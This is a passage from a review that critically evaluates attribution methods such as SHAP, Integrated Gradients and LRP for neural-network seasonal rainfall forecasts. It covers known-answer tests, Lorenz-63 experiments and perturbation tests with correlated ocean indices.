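Domingos and colleagues applied SHAP to the LSTM's forecasts for autumn and spring. Past rainfall had the greatest effect in both seasons. In autumn, air temperature about 1.5 kilometres up came second, and latitude and longitude were also among the leading inputs. In spring, latitude came second, ahead of the west-to-east wind and the temperature at that height. They conclude that the network is consistent with climatological principles.

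The SHAP results may be perfectly faithful to the model without explaining why one autumn is wetter than another, which is what a seasonal forecaster would want to know. A place's latitude never changes, so it cannot directly explain that difference. Past rainfall can carry information about the current year, but it also reflects whether a place is usually wet. If the SHAP baseline is an average over the whole continent, most of the difference to be explained comes from geography. If the baseline were the same place in an average year, latitude would score zero and the scores would show what was unusual about 2019.

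It is also somewhat unclear which inputs the network had. Domingos and colleagues write that they removed surface pressure and temperature at this height because they largely duplicated other variables. Yet the temperature ranks near the top in both seasons, and surface pressure appears in the explanation of a single spring forecast.

### Pacific temperatures and European autumn rain

Galván Fraile and colleagues avoided the problem of total rainfall by predicting anomalies. They used Pacific SST from 20°S to 75°N to estimate European rainfall in October to December, with data from 1901 to 2019. They tested the network on each year after training it on the other years. This makes good use of a short record, but a real forecaster could not train on later years.

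The network had significant skill only in northern Scandinavia, northern Spain and eastern central Europe. The correlation between the predicted and observed rainfall maps exceeded 0.4 in parts of the 1950s to 1970s but was near zero in the 2000s. The researchers attribute this to changes in the teleconnection itself. Between 1940 and 1969, La Niña tended to accompany more rain in western Europe, while in a later period El Niño did.

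Galván Fraile and colleagues averaged Integrated Gradients maps for wet autumns in western and central Europe, using 11 autumns from 1942 to 1969 and seven from 1970 to 2007. In the earlier period, most of the predicted rain was attributed to an area of the North Pacific near 40°N, 160°E. In the later period, the tropical Pacific also contributed. They link the change to stronger El Niño conditions in those seven autumns and to a different average position and strength of the jet stream.

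Each year's network trained on almost the same data as the others, so the networks for the two periods should be very similar. Most of the change in the attribution maps must then come from the input maps. With Integrated Gradients, a stronger El Niño produces higher scores in the tropics even if the network is unchanged. The change therefore does not mean that the network learned two separate relations.

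The North Pacific signal is ambiguous because there is no lead time. As with temperatures in western Canada, one circulation pattern may have affected both the ocean and the land, so the network could be using the ocean as an indicator of the winds. The same relation might be useless in a forecast made in September.

The journal published the referees' comments with the researchers' replies, beginning with *Response to Reviewer 1* (2025). The most serious criticism concerned the study's other example, which predicts spring temperatures in the tropical North Atlantic from winter temperatures in the tropical Pacific. One referee checked the individual attribution maps that the researchers had put online and found that the highest scores were usually outside the Pacific. The rectangular input region included a strip of the western tropical Atlantic, and the network was using it. Ocean temperatures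 persist from winter to spring, so part of the network's skill came from predicting Atlantic temperatures from earlier Atlantic temperatures.

Galván Fraile and colleagues masked the strip and retrained the network. Skill fell slightly around the Gulf of Mexico, but correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 or more remained, and the central Pacific became the main area on the attribution maps. Attribution had exposed a shortcut that the accuracy scores had not revealed. It worked because someone examined individual maps and because the unwanted input lay where nobody could mistake it for the intended driver.

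The same referee doubted that the rainfall network had captured a direct link with El Niño, because most individual maps highlighted oceans outside the tropics. The researchers responded with the comparison of the two periods described above. They agreed that a longer gap between the ocean and rainfall data would help separate the ocean's influence from that of the winds, but left this to future work in the final paper.

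Another referee asked whether such a short record justified deep learning instead of a regression with limits on its coefficients. Galván Fraile and colleagues answered that a purely linear model would have difficulty capturing the changing link with Europe, but reported no comparison with one. They did test the effect of random starting weights in the Atlantic example. The broad pattern stayed the same across ten runs, though all ten networks learned from the same few El Niño events. The sign of the scores varied in some less important regions.

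In the second round of review, recorded in *Author’s Response of second review of Assessing seasonal climate predictability* (2026), a referee objected that the researchers still treated associations as causes. They had not controlled for the North Atlantic Oscillation, a seesaw in air pressure that strongly affects European rain. The published paper states that the attributions reflect statistical associations and that establishing a cause would require dedicated experiments.

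### From spring oceans to Yangtze summer rain

Explaining a linear regression's forecast doesn't require an attribution method. Each ocean point contributes its coefficient times its temperature anomaly, and these contributions add up to the forecast. With zero anomalies as the baseline, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and the usual form of SHAP all give the same contributions. It is still uncertain whether the coefficients reflect the climate or chance patterns in the training years.

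Gao and colleagues had 261 ocean temperatures from March, April and May but only 47 training summers, from 1961 to 2007. With more inputs than years, an ordinary regression can fit the training data perfectly in endless ways. The researchers therefore added a penalty on the coefficients β:

penalty = λ₁ × Σ |βⱼ| + λ₂ × Σ √|cⱼₖ| × |βⱼ − sⱼₖβₖ|

The first part pushes coefficients towards zero. The second applies to pairs of inputs that vary together, where cⱼₖ is their covariance and sⱼₖ is its sign, +1 or −1. It pushes the two coefficients towards the same value if the temperatures rise and fall together, and towards opposite values if one rises as the other falls. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strengths of the two parts. The model also gives recent years more weight, because the links between the oceans and Yangtze rainfall have changed over the decades.

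In the test summers of 2008 to 2022, the model reached an R² of 0.45. LASSO, a regression with only the first part of the penalty, scored about 0.05 to 0.20 in test periods of up to 15 years, and a regression on Niño3.4 stayed below 0.1. The R² of 0.45 is lower than the 0.93 for South America, but it measures how well the model distinguishes wet summers from dry ones in a single region, which is much harder than distinguishing the Amazon from a desert.

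In the Niño3.4 region, the coefficients are positive in April and mostly negative in May. If they were +1 and −1, an anomaly of 1°C in April that fell to 0.4°C in May would add 0.6 to the forecast index, while one that stayed at 1°C would add nothing. The model therefore responds to how fast El Niño fades, not just to its strength, which agrees with earlier research on East Asian summers. A map of unsigned scores averaged over the spring would show high values in the Pacific but not the change of sign between April and May.

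Opposite coefficients on two very similar inputs can also result from an unstable regression. Gao and colleagues refitted the model 200 times on different selections of training years, and the contrast between April and May persisted in 81% of cases. The penalty probably discouraged this contrast too, since April and May temperatures in this region usually rise and fall together. The model also uses March temperatures south and southeast of Australia, which the researchers connect to a known route into East Asia, but this pattern was less stable. The March maps from the refits had a median correlation of only 0.63 with the original, compared with 0.86 for May. The smooth patches on all three maps are not evidence that the model relies on physical drivers, because the penalty favours smooth patterns.

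Gao and colleagues then checked whether the atmosphere behaves as the proposed mechanism requires by comparing summers in the highest and lowest quarters of the forecast index. In the high group, pressure in the middle atmosphere was higher south of the Yangtze and lower to the north, and winds carried more moisture towards the basin. The Niño3.4 regression gave a weaker version of this pattern.

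This comparison covers 1961 to 2022, and the researchers had fitted the index to the rainfall in most of those years. Even a meaningless combination of ocean temperatures that closely fitted the training rainfall would have separated wet summers from dry ones, and so produced the winds of a wet summer. A second result avoids this problem by using only the test years, in which the index had a correlation of 0.83 with the amount of moisture converging on the basin, against 0.21 for the Niño3.4 regression. Converging moisture is closely tied to rainfall, so a model that forecasts the rain well should also correlate well with the moisture. Still, the result shows that the index is related to a step between the ocean and the rain, which the attribution scores in the other three studies cannot show.

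The model predicted a wet summer for 2022, but the basin had a severe drought. Because the model had no information about the land, Gao and colleagues added May soil moisture from the Indo-China Peninsula. Adding soil moisture alone lowered R² from 0.45 to about 0.40, but multiplying it by Indian Ocean temperature raised R² to 0.61. The proposed explanation is that dry soil heats the air more, which, together with a warm Indian Ocean, helps a large area of high pressure extend westwards and steer moisture to the Yangtze. In 2022 the ocean was warm but the soil was wet, and the new term correctly lowered the rainfall forecast.

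With 15 test summers, the 95% range for the improvement runs from −0.01 to 0.27, so the improvement could be due to chance. The researchers also tried three versions of the soil term on the same test years. An earlier study of the record rains of 2020 had suggested the mechanism, and 2020 was one of the test years, so the researchers checked the result without that year and found an improvement of 0.12.

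### The inputs limit the possible explanations

Every method in this section can attribute a forecast only to the inputs the model was given. A map of the coefficients in Gao and colleagues' model could not have shown that soil moisture mattered until they added it as an input. Domingos and colleagues gave their network no ocean temperatures, so El Niño could appear only indirectly, through its effects on winds, pressure or past rainfall. Galván Fraile and colleagues gave theirs only Pacific Ocean temperatures. Integrated Gradients divides the whole predicted anomaly among the inputs, so it attributes all of it to the Pacific, even if temperatures there only reflect something happening in the Atlantic or the atmosphere.

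TelNet used an even narrower set of inputs. Pinheiro and Ouarda started with a pool of established climate indices and ranked them by partial mutual information, which measures how much information an index adds about later rainfall beyond what the already chosen indices provide. They kept the highest-ranked indices, and used only data up to 2001 so that the selection did not leak information from the test years. Before training began, every remaining index was therefore both a recognised climate pattern and a good statistical predictor of Ceará's rain.

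A plausible result was therefore likely from the start. Suppose earlier studies have linked six of the eight indices on a list to rainfall in the region. A network that ranked the indices at random would still put a documented driver first three times out of four. Its top result would usually agree with earlier research even though the network had learned nothing, so the tropical Atlantic's place at the top of TelNet's list is only modest evidence that TelNet relies on physical drivers.

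Limiting the inputs to a short list is still sensible when the aim is a good forecast, because a network that receives every ocean, the land surface and the stratosphere has many more chances to find a false link in sixty years of data. However, a short list also makes the explanation less likely to reveal a mistake or an unknown driver.

Researchers can make the check stricter while keeping the short list. They can add decoys, such as a random series or an index with its years shuffled, as Hertel and colleagues did with their noise inputs. If a decoy receives about as much weight as the El Niño index, the ranking means little. Researchers can also train separate models on rival regions, which Galván Fraile and colleagues designed NN4CAST to allow. For European rain, they would compare models trained on the Pacific alone, the Atlantic alone and both together. If the Atlantic alone predicted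 the rain equally well, the bright areas in the Pacific would no longer be good evidence that the Pacific drives it.

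## Testing attribution methods where the right answer is known

When an attribution map for a rainfall forecast leaves out a driver that climate scientists expected, either the network did not use that driver or the method failed to show its use. Researchers cannot tell which from a real forecast, because they would already have to know what the network does with each input.

Researchers test attribution methods on problems they construct themselves. They choose a formula that shows how much each input contributes to the result, generate examples from it, and train a network until it reproduces the results almost perfectly. They can then compare each method's attribution map with the contributions in the formula. In *Finding the right XAI method*, a guide to evaluating explainable AI (XAI) in climate science, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) point out that these contributions are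 only an approximate answer key, because the network may reach its results differently from the formula.

### An invented climate index

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built a test of this kind from one million artificial monthly maps of sea surface temperature anomalies at 458 points on a 10-degree grid. The values were random, but each pair of points was correlated as strongly as in observations. The maps cover the equivalent of about 83,000 years, far more than any seasonal forecasting study has.

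Each point then made its own contribution to an invented index of regional climate:

*y* = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Here xᵢ is the anomaly at point *i*, and Cᵢ is a line with five bends that passes through zero, so a point at its normal temperature contributes nothing. The bends allow one degree of warmth to have a different effect from one degree of cold, just as El Niño and La Niña do not have mirror-image effects on rainfall outside the tropics. Neighbouring points have similar lines. Because the index is a simple sum, the true contribution of point *i*, compared with a map of zero anomalies, is Cᵢ(xᵢ).

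The researchers trained a fully connected network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of the maps. The network accounted for just over 99% of the variation in the index on the other 100,000, compared with 65% for a linear regression. They then measured how closely each attribution map correlated with the map of true contributions.

The average correlation was about 0.8 for Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, the basic LRP rule and occlusion, a method that sets one point at a time to zero and records how much the output changes. It was almost zero for saliency, which uses only the gradient. If a point adds 2 units per degree, it contributes +2 when it is one degree warmer than normal and −2 when it is one degree cooler, but its gradient is 2 in both cases. Saliency may still have measured the network's sensitivity accurately.

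Integrated Gradients and occlusion are exact for any simple sum if the baseline is zero, so both would have achieved a correlation of 1 if the network had computed the formula itself. The correlation was 0.8, and almost all of the shortfall must come from the network, in which the ocean points contributed differently than in the formula even though it predicted the index with over 99% accuracy. Mamalakis and colleagues expected some mismatch for this reason. A seasonal rainfall network fits its target far less closely, so its attribution maps could differ much more from the real contributions, even if the attribution method makes no mistake.

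The test also cannot show which of the four leading methods is best, because they differ mainly in how they divide effects that depend on two inputs at once, and a simple sum has no such effects.

The test exposed a fault in the positive-only LRP rule. In one example, the Atlantic lowered the index, but the rule showed the whole Atlantic as raising it. When the network's output was negative, the rule made every score negative or zero. The rule found many of the important regions but not the direction of their effects.

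In a linear model, the positive-only rule leaves out inputs that lower the forecast, but in a network with hidden nodes it can make a worse error and credit them with raising it. Suppose a warm Atlantic adds 1 to a forecast through one hidden node and subtracts 3 through another, while the Pacific adds 5. The forecast is 3, and the Atlantic has lowered it by 2. The rule skips the node that subtracts and divides the 3 between the two positive contributions in proportion to their size, so the Pacific gets 2.5 and the Atlantic gets +0.5 instead of −2.

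### Circles, squares and atmospheric rivers

A convolutional network detects local patterns, so testing attribution methods on one requires images that contain shapes. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) used images of circular and square frames of random size and position, and the network had to decide which kind covered more area. After training on 450,000 images, it was right more than 99% of the time. Compared with a blank image, every pixel of a square is evidence for the answer "squares", and every pixel of a circle is evidence against it.

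| Method | Correlation with the truth, SST maps | Correlation with the truth, shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient and basic LRP rule | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Deep SHAP | not tested | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | about 0.6 in one example, ignoring signs | 0.1–0.2 |
| LRP, composite rule | not tested | 0.8–0.9 |

The scores for shapes come from individual images, but Mamalakis and colleagues found a similar ranking across many samples. The composite rule, which uses the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers and the basic rule in the fully connected layers, kept the signs and produced smooth maps. On its own, the positive-only rule again gave every shape the same sign. Toms and colleagues had suggested predicting categories to avoid the problems this rule has with quantities, but this network predicted categories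 and the signs were still wrong.

Gradient-based maps were noisier. In deep networks, the gradients at neighbouring points can become almost unrelated, an effect known as gradient shattering, which adds noise to the results of any method that uses those gradients.

The composite rule may have scored highest partly because of how the researchers defined the correct attribution. Their formula gives every pixel of a frame equal credit, but a network might recognise a square mainly by its corners. A method that spread credit over the whole frame would then match the formula better than one that showed the network's reliance on corners. A high score is therefore evidence that a method describes the network accurately only if the network solves the task the way the formula assumes.

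The researchers also subtracted 1 from every pixel, which gave the frames the value 0 and the background −1, and adjusted the network's biases so that all its outputs stayed the same. Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and most LRP rules then assigned no attribution to the frames and mostly highlighted their edges. For methods with a zero baseline, this is the baseline effect again, caused here only by a change of units. Deep SHAP barely changed, because it took its reference values from the training data.

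Mamalakis and colleagues then tested the methods on a realistic problem where the correct attribution was not known. They trained a deeper convolutional network to tell whether a map of winds and moisture contained no atmospheric rivers, one, or at least two. Experts had labelled 456 simulated days, which the researchers cut into segments to get 2,370 training examples. The network was right 62% of the time. In one correctly classified case with two atmospheric rivers, saliency, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and the basic LRP rule produced little but noise. The composite rule and Deep SHAP highlighted the winds in both atmospheric rivers.

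The researchers think gradient shattering causes the noise and consider the clearer maps more informative. This is plausible because the same methods were noisy on the shapes. But a network that was trained on so few examples and is wrong more than a third of the time may really respond to scattered points. If so, the noisy maps would be accurate and the clear ones would hide a weakness in the network. The researchers recommend explaining the rejected categories as well as the chosen one, and comparing several methods whose faults are known. Here, such a comparison would show that the methods disagree, but not which one is right.

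### Three equations with a known response

Higgs and colleagues used real equations instead of an invented sum. The Lorenz-63 system is a much simplified description of a fluid heated from below, and weather researchers have used it for decades to study chaos:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The products *xz* and *xy* make the effect of one variable depend on another, which the SST test did not allow. Over time, the three values trace a shape like a butterfly, circling in one wing for a while before crossing to the other. Near the crossing, a tiny change in the starting values can determine which wing they enter next.

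The researchers trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the three variables a quarter of a time unit ahead from their current values. The network accounted for 99.99% of the variation in the test data. Because the researchers knew the equations, they could also calculate how much a small change in each variable would alter each of the three later values. This gives nine sensitivities for any starting state. Weather forecasters call a model that calculates them a tangent-linear model.

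They turned these sensitivities into three references without using the network:

| Reference, calculated from the equations | Methods it matches |
|---|---|
| The sensitivities themselves | Saliency |
| Each sensitivity multiplied by the variable's current value | Input×Gradient, LRP |
| Sensitivities averaged along a path from the mean state, multiplied by the distance from that state | Integrated Gradients, SHAP |

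Methods agreed well with the reference made for them. Except for the positive-only LRP rule, the sizes of their scores correlated with that reference at 0.86 to 0.99. The correlation fell to 0.19 to 0.33 against a reference made for a different kind of method. The mismatch affected signs less, with 65 to 76% correct, compared with 90 to 100% for the matching reference.

A method can score low against a mismatched reference without having failed, because the reference measures a different quantity. Someone who expected Integrated Gradients to reproduce the physical sensitivities would wrongly blame the method or the network. The same caution applies to El Niño forecasts. Gan and colleagues mapped gradients and Lyu and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, so their maps could differ considerably even if their networks had learned the same thing.

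Although Higgs and colleagues used the positive-only rule in only one layer, its scores correlated less strongly with those of Input×Gradient (0.68) than the scores of two other LRP rules did (0.95). Two studies that both report using LRP may therefore not have used comparable methods.

For some methods, this test evaluates the network more than the method. Saliency is by definition the network's sensitivity to its inputs, so if it differs from the sensitivity calculated from the equations, the network has learned the wrong response. A difference for LRP or SHAP is harder to interpret because it could come from the network, the method, or a reference that matches the method only approximately.

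### Good forecasts with the wrong sensitivities

The network's forecasts were most accurate while the system circled in one wing and less so near the crossing. Higgs and colleagues found roughly the opposite pattern for the explanations. For each state, they measured how unevenly small changes grow by comparing the directions of fastest and slowest growth. For six of the seven methods, explanations matched their references better when growth was more uneven (rank correlations between unevenness and mismatch of −0.46 to −0.80). Forecast errors, however, tended to increase with unevenness (rank correlation 0.23).

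A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that in a calm state, the later value changes by 0.1 for each unit of *x* and by 0.02 for each unit of *y*, but the network has swapped the two. If *x* is one unit higher than usual, the forecast is off by only 0.08. Near the crossing, the true sensitivities might be 5 and 1, and the same swap would cause an error of 4. Because training reduces forecast errors, it corrects the mistake near the crossing long before the one in the calm state.

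A correlation of 0.23 is weak, so the result is only a tendency. The researchers also compared the pattern of the scores and ignored their overall size, so a small absolute error in a calm state could count as much as a large one near the crossing. Still, the result shows that a network can make an accurate forecast in a particular case without having learned the correct response to its inputs.

The Lorenz network did best when its inputs had little effect, whereas seasonal rainfall forecasts tend to do best in strong El Niño years, when the ocean has a large effect. The pattern could therefore be weaker or even reversed in seasonal forecasting. A comparable risk arises where rainfall hardly responds to the ocean. A network could keep its errors small there by always forecasting near-normal rain, and its attribution map would then show small sensitivities that training did little to constrain.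 Higgs and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether operational models show the same gap between accuracy and explanation.

### Checks that need no known answer

When no formula or equation is available, researchers can still check whether a method behaves sensibly. Bommer and colleagues did this with networks that looked at a map of annual temperature and named its decade. The maps came from 40 runs of a climate model covering 1920 to 2080. The researchers scored attribution methods on five properties, where 0 is no better than a map of random numbers and 1 is perfect. For the fully connected network, the results were:

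| Property | Check | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Slight noise in the input should barely change the map | 0.85–0.93 for all methods |
| Faithfulness | Replacing the highest-scoring points should change the output | up to 0.6, with Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and basic LRP best |
| Randomisation | Disturbing the network's weights should change the map | 0.58–0.99, with gradient methods such as saliency best |
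| Complexity | A few points should have most of the total score | up to 0.47 |
| Localisation | The highest scores should lie in a region chosen beforehand | up to 0.33 |

Some of these properties are questionable goals for an attribution map of a rainfall forecast. El Niño covers much of the tropical Pacific, so an accurate map may have to highlight a broad area, which would count as needless complexity. A method could be perfectly robust by drawing the same map for every forecast, whatever the forecast relied on. Higgs and colleagues add that in a chaotic system, a small change in the input may rightly produce a very different explanation.

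Localisation is in effect a test of physical plausibility, because researchers choose the region they expect to matter. Bommer and colleagues chose the North Atlantic because an earlier study had found that its cooling patch helped a similar network. When all the methods scored poorly, the researchers suspected that their region was in the wrong place or was the wrong size. They may be right, but a low score can then reflect a problem with the method, the network or the researchers' expectations.

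A more basic worry is that a method may highlight the Pacific whatever the network does, and randomisation tests check for this. In the main version, the researchers add noise to the weights of one layer at a time and compare the new map with the original. If the map stays the same, it can't be showing what the network learned. In a second version, they leave the network unchanged and make a map for a category that the network did not predict. The positive-only LRP rule did worst in both tests.

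Attribution methods such as Input×Gradient did worse than saliency when the researchers randomised the weights, probably because these methods multiply by the input. Suppose the Pacific is 2 degrees above normal and the Atlantic 0.1, and the network gives both a weight of 1. The scores are 2 and 0.1. If random numbers change the weights to 0.5 and −1.5, the scores become 1 and −0.15, and the Pacific is still by far the brightest region. Forecasting researchers could check for this with little extra work by publishing the map from a randomised network next to the one from the trained network.

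No method was best at everything. For this task, Bommer and colleagues would choose the basic LRP rule and add a smoothed gradient map to make up for its weakness in the randomisation check. The composite LRP rule, which had done well earlier, was the most robust method for the convolutional network but was less faithful than the other leading methods. This fits the suspicion that its smooth maps partly reflect the shape of the task instead of the network's calculation. However, the faithfulness check is also imperfect, because replacing points can create maps unlike any the network saw in training.

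Researchers can also apply different attribution methods to a problem whose physics is well understood. *Evaluating the Trustworthiness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Hoffman, Mazloff and colleagues, 2025) does this with forecasts of day-to-day Arctic sea ice movement. The inputs were the wind, the previous day's ice movement and the ice concentration. Earlier research had found that local wind explains up to 70% of the variation in ice movement over short periods, and that the link weakens near coasts.

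The researchers compared three measures over the whole Arctic: how much variation each input explained in a linear regression, how much accuracy a convolutional network lost when they shuffled that input in time, and the network's LRP scores. On average, all three ranked wind first, the previous day's ice movement second and ice concentration third, which agrees with the physics.

The maps agreed much less. In the regression, wind mattered most in the central Arctic, as expected, but in the shuffling test it mattered more near coasts. LRP showed that wind's influence was fairly even across the Arctic, and at most locations it scored the previous day's ice movement higher than wind. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the methods measure different things and that LRP may have difficulty separating wind from ice movement because the two vary together. They also used absolute LRP scores, so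 their maps could not show whether the effect of wind had the right sign.

A seasonal rainfall study usually has to show which part of the ocean matters, often with a single input variable. The methods tested here were least consistent at locating important regions. The agreement of several methods on the most important variable therefore gives little reason to trust the regions highlighted on an attribution map.

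### How far the results carry over to real oceans

Neighbouring ocean points have nearly the same temperature anomaly, so a network can forecast about equally well with different weights on them. Suppose that rain depends on only one of two neighbouring points, at 10 millimetres per degree, and that both are always equally warm. One network might learn weights of 10 and 0, another 5 and 5, and a third 20 and −10. All three would make identical forecasts, but a perfect attribution method would produce a different map for each. In the third map, warmth at one of the points would appear to reduce rain.

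Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues measured this effect with the artificial SST maps in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (2025). They increased the correlation between ocean points step by step, invented a new formula for each step, and trained several networks on each formula. They also varied the number of training maps from 1,000 to one million. Stronger correlation could make the attribution maps differ greatly between networks. Their results suggest that this happened mainly because the networks had learned very different ways of solving the same problem.

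Researchers can check attribution maps without a known answer by training the same network several times from different random starting weights and comparing the maps. If the maps differ widely, a single map is weak evidence about the climate, although it may still be useful for finding faults in the network that produced it.

Krell and colleagues also tried LIME but left it out of their analysis because its maps had almost no agreement with the true attributions. Gibson and colleagues had used LIME to explain seasonal forecasts for the western United States, so this result is a further reason for caution about their explanations. It may not apply to their random forest, though, because that model received summary patterns instead of separate ocean points.

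Scoring whole patches of ocean instead of single points made the maps vary much less. In the example above, the two points together contribute 10 millimetres per degree in all three networks. However, scoring patches loses detail. *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models*, a study of a network that forecasts coastal fog, also found that explanations were highly sensitive to how the researchers grouped the grid cells. It recommends comparing several groupings, because each can reveal patterns of a different size.

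Patches do not solve the problem of distant oceans that vary together. El Niño warms parts of the Indian Ocean, so a network can detect it from either the Pacific or the Indian Ocean. Combining the two oceans into one group would give a stable score, but it would also hide which ocean the network relies on, which a forecaster may want to check.

A map can also be perfectly faithful to the network and still mislead a reader about the climate. Suppose the Pacific is 2 degrees warmer than normal, with 1.2 degrees due to El Niño and 0.8 to long-term warming, and the Atlantic is 0.8 degrees warmer because of long-term warming alone. If only El Niño affects the rain, a good network could subtract the Atlantic anomaly from the Pacific anomaly to isolate the 1.2 degrees. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline would then attribute +2 to the Pacific and −0.8 to the Atlantic. These values match the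 network's computation, but the Atlantic has no effect on the rain, and the network uses it only to measure the warming.

The known-answer tests are also much easier than seasonal forecasting in other respects. The SST formula had no interactions between oceans, and its network had 900,000 training maps, far more examples than seasonal networks have. Higgs and colleagues call Lorenz-63 a best case because it has only three variables, its equations are fully known, and its behaviour does not drift as the real climate does. In seasonal forecasting, the relation between ocean and rain is uncertain.

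A method's failures in these tests are therefore a better guide to how it will perform on real forecasts than its successes. The positive-only LRP rule loses the sign of an effect in a simple sum and is unlikely to recover it in a real forecast, so it is a poor choice for checking whether a driver makes a season wetter or drier. Integrated Gradients reached a correlation of 0.8 with the truth in the same test, but it may not do as well with sixty winters of data and thousands of ocean points.

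A forecasting study could test attribution under its own conditions by keeping its real ocean maps, network and number of training years, but replacing the observed rainfall with rainfall calculated from a known driver, plus a realistic amount of random noise. The researchers would then train the network several times and count how often the attribution maps identified that driver with the correct sign. If sixty winters were too few to recover a known driver, a plausible map from the real rainfall would deserve little weight.

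## Changing the inputs and comparing with physical models

The correct attribution map for a real rainfall forecast is unknown, but researchers can test a map's implications with a perturbation test. They change or remove chosen inputs, run the trained network again and see how the forecast changes. If the map attributes most of the extra rain in a wet forecast to the tropical Pacific, removing the Pacific anomaly from the input should remove most of that rain from the forecast.

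### Running the network on edited maps

A network might forecast 30 millimetres more rain than normal, with attribution scores of 24 for the Pacific and 6 for the other oceans. When researchers set the Pacific anomaly to zero, the forecast should drop to about 6 millimetres above normal. If it stays at 25, the attribution map is wrong about how much the network relies on the Pacific. The match need not be exact, because part of the forecast rain may depend on two oceans at once. Researchers also need a control in which they erase an equally large region with low scores, because erasing any large region might change the forecast.

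Gradients may not predict how a network responds to changes as large as a real anomaly. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, using the El Niño network that Chen, Cui and colleagues had explained with signed gradients. For each of 11 El Niño events and each input month, they changed SST and winds together, following the pattern of the observed anomalies. They did this separately in the eastern tropical Pacific, the tropical North Atlantic and the tropical Indian Ocean. In every case, the forecast index changed by nearly the amount the gradients implied, so the gradients describe this network well even for changes of realistic size.

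Altering SST and winds together matters because editing inputs can easily create states that never occur in the climate. During El Niño, the winds, the clouds and the Indian Ocean all change along with the Pacific. If researchers erase only the Pacific anomaly, El Niño winds blow over a normal Pacific, and the map has an artificial edge around the erased region. As with the mixed oceans in SHAP, the network's response to such a map is unreliable. Higgs and colleagues argue that changing one input of an Earth system model independently of the others generally breaks physical consistency. The shuffling test on the western United States forecasts has the same weakness.

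Erasing a region from an ocean temperature map creates an unrealistic input, which can make the network's reliance on that region look larger or smaller than it is. The forecast may change sharply because the map is unrealistic, even if the network normally makes little use of the region. Or it may hardly change, because the network can infer the missing temperatures from the surrounding ocean. Higgs and colleagues suggest changing physically coherent groups of inputs together. Researchers could also fill the region with values from another real year, though these may not match the surrounding temperatures at the region's borders.

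### A dry summer forecast for central China

Dynamical models predict large-scale winds and pressure more reliably than they predict rain. *Interpretable AI predicts a 2026 summer dry anomaly in central China* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a neural network to estimate rainfall from the circulation that dynamical models predict. Predictions that started between March and May consistently gave a dry summer in central China.

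The researchers propose that warm water in the central equatorial Pacific favours an anticlockwise circulation over the western North Pacific, the South China Sea and South China, and that this circulation brings northerly winds to central China and carries moisture away. LRP ranked these northerly winds as the most important input. When the researchers removed the features that LRP had marked, the dry anomaly practically disappeared.

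The result is evidence that the LRP map is faithful, because the forecast would have stayed dry if LRP had marked winds that the network hardly used. It is not evidence that northerly winds make central China dry, since a network that had wrongly learned to forecast Chinese drought from winds over Alaska would also lose its dry forecast once someone removed those winds. Physical reasoning about moisture, rather than the perturbation test, supports the link between northerly winds and dry weather.

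The network also covers only the second half of the chain, from circulation to rain. The dynamical predictions supply the first half, from ocean to circulation, and editing the network's inputs cannot show whether those predictions are right. Wang and colleagues offer some evidence from past years that resembled 2026, when their method had more skill than usual. Those years tended to have warm water in the central equatorial Pacific from the preceding winter into summer. But the 2026 warming began only after February, in the far east of the basin, so the past years may be a weaker guide than they seem.

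The rain that fell from June to August provides a direct test of the forecast, but one summer is little evidence. Suppose dry forecasts come true half the time when the network has skill and a third of the time when it has none. If we start with a 50% probability that the network has skill, a correct dry forecast raises it to 60% and an incorrect one lowers it to 43%. Agreement with other forecasts is even weaker evidence, because they are also predictions. *Meteorologists warn of hotter, wetter summer ahead* (Li, 2026) reported in May that China's National Climate Center expected floods in the north and drought in the south, but central China lies between the two.

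### Two ocean indices that vary together

A perturbation test can identify the index that a network uses, but with correlated drivers this may not be the one that affects the rain. Suppose two ocean indices have a correlation of 0.9, and only the first affects winter rainfall, explaining 25% of its variance. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first index then has a correlation of √0.25 = 0.50 with rain. The second has no effect of its own, but because it follows the first, its correlation with rain is

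0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45

The average of the two indices has a standard deviation of √0.95, so its correlation with rain is

(0.50 + 0.45) / 2 ÷ √0.95 = 0.49

Three networks that use the first index, the average and the second index would therefore have almost the same skill:

| Network uses | Correlation with rain | Effect of setting the first index to zero | Effect of setting the second index to zero |
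|---|---|---|---|
| First index | 0.50 | forecast anomaly disappears | none |
| Average of both | 0.49 | loses about half | loses about half |
| Second index | 0.45 | none | forecast anomaly disappears |

Forty winters are too few to tell these forecasts apart. The correlations with rain, 0.50 and 0.45, differ by 0.05, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.06. In roughly one 40-winter record out of five, the second index would have the higher correlation. It would take about 250 winters for a difference of 0.05 to be twice its standard error.

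The perturbation test separates the three networks immediately because it needs no rainfall data, but the third network passes as convincingly as the first. An attribution map assigns the third network's forecast entirely to the second index, and removing that index removes the forecast anomaly, even though the index has no effect on rain.

The edits in the table are also unrealistic. When the first index is at 2, the second is usually near 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Setting the second index to zero moves it more than four standard deviations from that value, which would almost never happen in a real winter. If the researchers instead lower both indices together, as they would fall in reality, all three forecasts drop and the researchers can no longer tell the networks apart. A reasonable compromise is to move the second index by only 0.44, which stays within the range of the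 training data. Because a trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, even a small response is easy to measure.

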